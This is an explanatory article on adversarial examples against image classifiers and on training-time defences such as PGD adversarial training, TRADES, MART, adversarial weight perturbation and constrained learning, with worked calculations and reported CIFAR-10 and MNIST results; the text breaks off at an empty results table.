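# Robustness constraints during training as a defence against adversarial examples

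## What is an adversarial example, and what can training do about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. A person doesn't notice the change, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. The United States standards institute, NIST (2025), lists similar attacks on speech recognition, video, text and malware detection. One family of defences adds a requirement during training that the model should give the right answer at every input close to a training input, as well as at the training input itself.

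### The classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.02 when that probability is 98% and about 3.9 when it is 2%.

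Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the model's weights. At each step, the software uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises with each of the 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker uses it to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

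### Which changes count

Without a limit the exercise would be trivial. A large enough change destroys the content of an image, as Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out, and a wrong answer then proves nothing. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set, the collection of changes δ that the attacker may add to x. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey, write it as

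B(x, ε) = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 }.

‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, measured in some norm. In the L-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but each only slightly. In the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Fenaux and colleagues use the customary limits for L-infinity attacks: 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows up to eight steps up or down. The same ε allows very different changes in the two norms. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74.

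Limiting the norm of a change is a way to keep the correct answer the same. It is safe to assume this works for photographs when colour values change by at most eight steps, but it may not be for other data.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, so it depends on how strong that attack is. Suppose a weak attack leaves 70 of 100 test images correctly classified and a stronger one, within the same perturbation set, leaves 40. The number of images the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set is then at most 40, and may be lower, because even the stronger attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. NIST describes a history of defences that appeared effective against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

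Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, but can use them to estimate by trial a useful direction in which to change the input. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the real target.

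Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because the owners keep the weights secret, and think that query limits can stop most black-box attacks. They therefore see transfer as the main practical threat. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that attackers do better when the substitute resembles the target. On CIFAR-10, perturbations built on a hardened substitute reduced the accuracy of hardened targets by, on average, at least 4.6 percentage points more than perturbations built on an ordinary one. Most research on defences still assumes a white-box attacker, because a model that withstands the best attack possible with full knowledge also withstands attackers who know less, provided they keep to the same perturbation set.

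Real attackers may not keep to the perturbations that training covers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without computing any gradients.

### The discovery

Researchers studied adversarial examples in spam filters before image classifiers. By 2004, several had shown that small edits to a message could get it past a linear spam filter. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, therefore dispute the common belief that the field began in 2014. In 2013, two groups independently showed that gradient-based searches could defeat neural networks too. Battista Biggio and colleagues did so for small networks, as well as for linear classifiers and support vector machines.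 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did so for the deep networks that then led image recognition, and gave adversarial examples their name.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2 norm, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in range. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they used a standard optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until the label flipped. The method worked on every sample they tried, for every network. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

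General fragility to noise could not explain this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the group added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples could also fool networks other than the one they were built against. The group split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on them. When the perturbations were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, examples built against a network from one half fooled a network of the same design from the other half 43% of the time, while random noise of equal size caused 2.7% errors. With the original, smaller perturbations, the error rate was only 5.9%, so most of the examples did not transfer.

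### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare but densely scattered pockets of the input space because deep networks are so non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a model that has no hidden layers.

Take a linear score over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image,

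s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b,

where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may move each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every value whose weight is positive and raises every value whose weight is negative. Each move shifts the score by a mere 0.0003, but all 3,072 moves push the same way, and together they come to about 0.96. In general the largest possible shift is

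ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or slightly less where a pixel already sits near 0 or 1 and has no room to move.

Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on the image's clean score. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a clean score of 0.5 means 62% cat. After the attack the score is −0.46, which means 61% dog. An image with a clean score of 3 is still classified as a cat after any attack within the limit.

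If the changes are random noise of the same size, with each move equally likely to be positive or negative, most of the moves cancel. The typical shift is then only about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the worst case. The largest possible shift also depends on the norm. Under an L2 limit, it is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a limit of 0.5 would allow a shift of only 0.28 in this model.

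Goodfellow and colleagues stress the role of dimension. The L-infinity size of a change does not grow with the number of inputs, but its effect on the score can. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with weights of the same average size even half the limit, 4/255, would shift the score by almost 24. (Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so this is a tendency and no forecast.)

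Although deep networks are nonlinear, their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. Near a given input, the loss should therefore be roughly a linear function of the input, with the input gradient as the weights. The best attack on that approximation changes each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation, whereas the earlier search needed a long optimisation. With ε at 0.25, it caused a network to misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Although this ε is large, MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

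The linear account also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Different models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that fools one model should also fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on examples that fooled both a deep network and a second model. A linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, while a markedly non-linear model did so 54.3% of the time.

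Later evidence counts against the literal claim that linearity explains adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each region. If linearity alone were the cause, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they did not. It also found significantly more non-linearity along the line between the two than along lines in random directions, and concluded that the linear explanation is false. That seems right for the literal claim, but a weaker one survives. Even when the function is not linear along the way, the gradient at the clean image indicates a damaging direction well enough that a single step along its signs usually causes a misclassification.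 Defences that train on inputs made this way need only the weaker claim. Other explanations start from, for example, the dimension of the set of inputs that a model assigns to one class.

### Where a defence can intervene

Ordinary training does not encourage robustness, since its loss depends only on the training inputs themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that is flat around each training point and still separates the classes, which a linear model cannot do. The training procedure has to explicitly encourage the network to learn such a function.

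In the linear example, training on the worst allowed input is equivalent to subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the model's margin before computing the loss. Training can then lower the loss by widening the margins or by shrinking weights that contribute little. Once an image's margin is large enough, the subtraction has little further effect on the weights for that image. No such formula exists for deep networks, so adversarial training, the main method of this kind, searches at each step for a perturbation that maximises the loss, then updates the weights to reduce that loss.

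Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on MNIST, giving equal weight in the objective to clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size as a control, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, as expected, since the effects of random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out. The 17.9% figure makes the model look more robust than it was, because the test used the same single-step attack as the training. The adversarially trained network's average confidence on the images it misclassified was still 81.4%.

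Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a component around it. Fenaux and colleagues distinguish detection, which tries to recognise and reject altered inputs, from purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the classifier. Both are attractive because they avoid retraining the model, but an attacker who knows about the extra component can design the perturbation to get past it too. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did so for ten detection methods, and NIST now describes detection as no easier than building a robust model. Some defences also owed their good results to gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. NIST names three classes of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification, which proves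 properties of a trained model. The last two can provide certified robustness, a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the prediction on a given input.

### Sensitivity without an attacker

Tekeste and colleagues use the term adversarial robustness for malicious changes only, not natural noise. Scientific machine learning, which Brown University's *What is Scientific Machine Learning?* describes as drawing on both machine learning and scientific computing, doesn't fit neatly into that division. Its practitioners often train a surrogate, a learned model that replaces a slower scientific computation, and feed it measurements that contain error. Without assuming an attacker, the US Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (2019) lists noisy and uncertain inputs among the field's difficulties and ties the credibility of its results to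 methods that withstand small perturbations in data or computation.

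## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause at each input without leaving the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct label of the input x, θ is the model's weights, and L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss after adding a change δ from the perturbation set B(x, ε) to x. The label stays y because the allowed changes should not alter the correct answer. E is the average over all pairs (x, y) that the task produces, but developers use the average over their training set instead.

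The maximisation, or inner problem, is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change while the weights are fixed. The minimisation, or outer problem, is the training. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the order of the two matters. Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the attacker moves second, knows the weights, and can choose a different change for every input.

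If the highest loss anywhere in an image's perturbation set is below 0.69, the model is guaranteed to classify the image correctly under every allowed change, because it puts more than half of its probability on the correct class throughout the set. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and exact methods for finding it are far too slow to run on every image at every training step.

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. A survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, credits Ruitong Huang and colleagues with first defining a min-max problem for training classifiers against adversarial examples, in 2015. This objective uses only altered inputs, whereas earlier experiments had mixed clean and altered ones.

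### One training step

The standard method for the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 colour scale and ran PGD for seven steps of size 2.

Each training step begins with a batch, a small random sample of training images. The software adds a random number between −8 and 8 to every colour value. It then computes the input gradient and moves each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. As a formula, the move from xᵗ to xᵗ⁺¹ is

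xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the perturbation set with the nearest point inside it.

Under an L-infinity limit, projecting means clipping each value separately. For example, a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless its gradient changes sign, which can happen because each step recomputes the gradient after the other values have changed too. Under an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

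After the seventh step, the software computes the gradient of the loss on the altered batch with respect to the weights and updates the weights as in ordinary training. It then uses the updated weights to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

Without the random start, every search would begin at the clean image, and training could produce a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training inputs and steep a short distance away. The search would then start in a useless direction. According to Mądry and colleagues, one random start per image is enough because the image gets a new one on the next pass through the data. Developers often also include some of the ordinary loss on clean images, which tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

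The fast gradient sign method instead takes a single step of size ε from the clean image:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The single-step method needs one input gradient per batch, while the PGD search above needs seven. But it relies on the gradient at the clean image remaining a good guide all the way to the edge of the perturbation set, whereas PGD can adjust its direction at each step. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) strongly discourage using the single-step method for either attack or defence.

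### A model with an exact answer

For a linear model with two classes, a single step finds the worst change. For example, a logistic model with weights (2, −1) and no constant term gives the input (0.5, 0.2) a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the input's label is +1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.37.

The attacker can change each value by at most 0.1. The input gradient is about (−0.62, 0.31), so the attacker lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. At the resulting point, (0.4, 0.3), the score falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to about 0.47. PGD reaches the same point more slowly. It starts from a random δ = (0.05, −0.03) and moves in steps of 0.04 to (0.01, 0.01), (−0.03, 0.05), (−0.07, 0.09) and then (−0.11, 0.13), which the projection cuts back to (−0.1, 0.1).

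For any linear score w·x + b, as in the cat-and-dog model earlier, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With a label y of +1 or −1, the loss depends only on the margin, y(w·x + b), and falls as the margin grows. The change δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) takes the whole shift off the margin, so the highest loss is

ln(1 + exp(−[ y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ])),

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, stands for that sum. In the example it is 3, so the margin drops by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

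That subtraction can sharply raise a model's error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images given the worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, the common technique of adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. However, weight decay keeps pushing the weights towards zero even when every margin is large. In a deep network, it also greatly overestimates the damage an attacker can do. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the first layer of a deep MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%. Adversarial training of the same kind of network worked well with ε at 0.25.

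In the two-weight example, with a learning rate of 1, one update on the altered input (0.4, 0.3) changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89) and lowers the highest loss within the perturbation set from 0.474 to 0.439. An update on the clean input instead gives weights of about (2.16, −0.94) and a highest loss of 0.444. The difference in loss is small after one update, but training on the altered input moves the second weight closer to zero than training on the clean input does. That weight, which an attacker can exploit, contributes little to the clean score.

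### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

The weight update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, explains why this is usually valid.

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one input and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. If a single perturbation δ* gives the maximum, then under mild conditions

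∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. Suppose the attacker had only two options, A with a loss of 0.9 and B with a loss of 0.7. A small enough change in the weights moves both losses slightly but leaves A the worse of the two, so the maximum changes exactly as A's loss does. With a continuous range of options the worst point can drift as the weights change, but the drift has no first-order effect on the maximum. In the logistic example, differentiating the formula for the highest loss gives −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3), the same as the ordinary weight gradient at the altered input.

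The conditions are that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies continuously. Most networks violate the second condition because they contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

Ties between perturbations are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the maximum loss, even if several perturbations tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The same problem arises with just two weights. Suppose perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, and the gradient of the loss is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. A step against A's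 gradient moves the weights in the direction (−1, −2). A's loss falls, but B's loss rises at a rate of −1 + 4 = 3, so the maximum rises however small the step. The corollary's proof showed that the maximum rises when the weights move along the gradient. That doesn't imply that the maximum falls when they move the opposite way, because the maximum can have a kink where perturbations tie.

In this example, lowering the first weight alone would reduce both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such directions by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for text models. On CIFAR-10, the original method increased robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation,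 a widely used way of rescaling values inside a network, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Their counterexample invalidates the general proof but gives little reason to expect the usual update to fail in practice.

### What an approximate search loses

For deep networks, PGD typically ends at a local maximum, so the theorem no longer applies to the full perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is reasonable if the search has found a real adversarial example, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at the wrong point is zero, so training cannot proceed.

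Adversarial training with PGD doesn't guarantee robustness, because any perturbation PGD finds gives only a lower bound on the highest loss. If that bound falls during training, the model may have become more robust, or training may have produced gradient masking, which also lowers the measured loss.

*From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports that, in practice, the better the inner search, the better the training works. In its demonstration on a small MNIST network, with an ε of 0.1 and 20 PGD steps, adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 71% to 2.8%. Running the attack for 40 steps raised the error only to 2.9%, and adding a random start made no real difference. This is some evidence that the network had not merely adapted to the attack used in training.

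The search has been proven to succeed only in simpler settings. Mianjy and Arora prove in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that PGD converges for two-layer networks if the attacker maximises a modified loss. Their result for the whole training procedure also assumes that a linear boundary can separate the classes.

Even an exact search for the highest loss can miss errors when there are more than two classes. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two other classes 30% each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92, but the answer is still right. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first perturbation and misses the error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey,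 Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue against having the attacker and the model compete over a single quantity.

### The experiments of 2017

To see whether PGD finds good maxima, Mądry and colleagues took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each. The searches ended in many places, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist; the experiment suggests only that gradient searches rarely find them.

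"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for a network trained on adversarial MNIST images, which were generated with an ε of 0.3 and 40 attack steps of size 0.01. The network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack on it, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A network of the same design without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which fell to 6.4% under the single-step fast gradient sign method.

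Only 3 of the 32 filters in the MNIST network's first layer were active, and each filtered out pixels below a certain brightness. This shortcut removes most small changes to dark pixels because the digits are almost purely black and white. When Mądry and colleagues built such features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled the network on every test image. The same shortcut does not work for colour photographs, which is probably one reason why the results on CIFAR-10 were so much lower.

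The CIFAR-10 experiments used two networks, each trained in three ways: on clean images, on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and on images altered by PGD. The simple network was a ResNet, a standard image-recognition design, and the wide one had layers ten times as wide. The table gives their accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
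|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained with FGSM were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, yet PGD fooled them every time. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that a single-step attack produces, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust. At smaller values of ε, the loss is often close to linear within the perturbation set, so single-step training is a reasonable substitute.

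PGD training gave real protection but lowered accuracy on clean images. The wide network's robust accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, 45.8% under a 20-step attack, and 46.8% under a different attack based on a loss function by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Attacks were less effective without access to the network's weights. When PGD examples were built on an independently trained copy, the network still classified 64.2% of the images correctly.

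Mądry and colleagues also concluded that robustness requires larger networks. They argue that a simple boundary may be enough to separate a set of points, but separating the boxes of allowed changes around those points can take a much more complicated one. Their evidence is clearest on MNIST, where they started with a network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks learned to classify clean digits under ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image when trained with PGD. Larger networks could fit the altered images, and their loss under attack fell as their size increased.

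On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. Mądry and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 results "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, still used PGD to search for adversarial examples, taking ten steps of 2/255 within the same limit. With much larger models, far more data and a modified loss, they reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test that combines four attacks. By their estimate, the ten-step search makes each training iteration use nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

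## What other training objectives aim at the same robustness?

In plain adversarial training, the attack raises the same loss that the weight update lowers. Zhao and colleagues write the general procedure with one loss for the attack and another for the update, and the two need not match. Most alternatives change at least one of these losses. Some methods also perturb the weights, and some skip the attack and penalise the slope of the loss instead.

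### TRADES

A model can be wrong under attack because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because the clean image lies so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change carries it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

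robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in B(x, ε) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a cat as 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, and the attack shifts these probabilities to 60% and 40%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 6 the total is 1.46.

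The divergence term doesn't involve the label, so PGD now looks for the change to the image that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction, whether or not the clean prediction is right. It can't start at the clean image, because the divergence has a gradient of zero there, so TRADES first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues then took ten steps of 0.007 within a limit of 0.031, or just under 8/255. The weight update lowers the sum of the two terms.

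The weight β sets how much a stable prediction counts relative to a correct one. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a β of 0.1 gave 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 26.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. With β at 1, the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and with β at 5, they were 81.7% and 50.6%. A very large β favours a model that gives every input the same answer, which no attack can change. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, an objective of this form limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, but their extension to more classes is a heuristic.

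With β set to 6, a wide network trained with TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, in which attackers saw only the predicted labels. The perturbations needed to fool it were on average 11% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

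Much of that nine-point lead seems to come from other differences in training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares both methods on the same wide architecture, each at its best checkpoint. Under 20-step PGD, TRADES scored 56.3% and plain adversarial training scored 56.1%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 53.1% and 52.6%.

One difference is when training stops. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, where robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that stopping before this happens matches the gains of almost all earlier proposals, including TRADES. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* adds that the released TRADES code itself stops early, and that its weight decay and handling of batch normalisation also differ from theirs. The original comparison therefore varied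 more than the objective.

### MART

Strictly speaking, an adversarial example exists only where the model classifies the clean image correctly, yet adversarial training perturbs every training image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, took this as the starting point for MART, which gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. For an altered image x′, its loss is

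BCE( p(x′), y ) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ),

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets λ to 6, following the original paper. If the model gives the correct class 90% on the clean image, the divergence counts 0.6 times. If it gives only 20%, the divergence counts 4.8 times.

BCE, a boosted form of cross-entropy, adds a penalty for the strongest wrong class:

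BCE( p(x′), y ) = −ln p_y(x′) − ln( 1 − highest probability of any wrong class ).

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 50% on the adversarial example x′. One wrong class at 40% adds 0.51 to MART's loss, but if no wrong class exceeds 10%, at most 0.11 is added. MART finds x′ with the same search as plain adversarial training and changes only the loss used to update the weights.

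MART's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. In the wide-network results of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, it had the highest accuracy of the three methods under 20-step PGD, at 58.6%, but the lowest under AutoAttack, at 51.1%. SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries without access to the weights, should be a clearly weaker attack than PGD. Accuracy under SPSA was five points higher than under PGD for plain adversarial training, but for MART the difference was only 0.3 points. This suggests that MART's advantage under PGD comes partly from gradients that are less useful to the attacker, a mild form of gradient masking.

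### Perturbing the weights as well

Robust overfitting leaves a large gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. In one run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 ended with 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* links this gap to how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Before test robustness peaked, the loss was nearly flat around the current weights, and it grew steeper as the gap widened.

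Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) therefore adds a second attacker, who alters the weights:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over δ in B(x, ε) of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ].

All images share the same change v, whereas each image has its own δ. In each layer, v may be at most a small fraction of the size of the weights, for example 0.5%. The limit is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights can be meaningless. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

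Each training step starts with the usual ten-step PGD search for altered images. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that most raises the average loss on those images, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. The extra weight step adds about 8% to the training time. Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss comparably, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

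On a ResNet-18, AWP raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best point in training. At the end of training the gain was larger, from 44.4% to 54.7%, because AWP prevented most of the overfitting. It also improved all three methods on the wide network:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training + AWP | 85.6% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
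| TRADES | 84.7% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| TRADES + AWP | 85.4% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2% | 58.6% | 51.1% |
| MART + AWP | 84.4% | 60.7% | 54.2% |

The robust accuracies are slightly overstated, since each comes from whichever saved version of the network did best against that attack. Still, AWP's gains of 1.4 to 3.1 points under AutoAttack are larger than the half-point by which TRADES beat plain adversarial training. A flat loss isn't enough by itself, since early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods compared but not the highest test robustness, because it also stopped the network from fitting the training images well.

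### A ceiling in place of a hand-set weight

A developer who uses TRADES has to guess a value of β and see what accuracy results. Another approach is to state a requirement and let training find the weight. One version minimises the ordinary loss subject to a ceiling on the worst-case loss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, put the ceiling on the ordinary loss instead:

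minimise E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] subject to E [ L(θ, x, y) ] ≤ ρ.

This asks for the most robust model among those that do well enough on clean data. Gradient methods can't enforce such a condition directly, so training uses a multiplier ν, which is never negative, and works on

max over ν of min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) + ν · ( L(θ, x, y) − ρ ) ].

The multiplier plays the part of a hand-set weight on the clean loss, but training keeps adjusting it:

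ν ← max( 0, ν + η · (average clean loss − ρ) ).

With a ceiling of 0.8 and a step size η of 0.1, an average clean loss of 1.3 raises ν by 0.05, and one of 0.7 lowers it by 0.01. In the experiments, the clean loss began above the ceiling, so ν rose. After several passes through the data, the clean loss dropped below the ceiling and ν fell again, which put relatively more weight on the worst-case loss. If the ceiling is on the worst-case loss instead, the same rule applies with the two losses swapped.

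The guarantees for a fixed penalty cover only the weighted sum of the losses. Robey, Chamon and colleagues proved that a solution of the multiplier problem also approximately satisfies the loss ceiling on new data. The proof assumes that the model is sufficiently flexible and that there is enough data for the average training losses to match those on new data. Some evidence supports the second assumption for the worst-case loss of deep networks, but it has not been proved in general.

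Their algorithm, DALE, changes the attack too. It adds random noise to every PGD step, so that it samples damaging perturbations instead of always climbing towards the worst one. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report these results under 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
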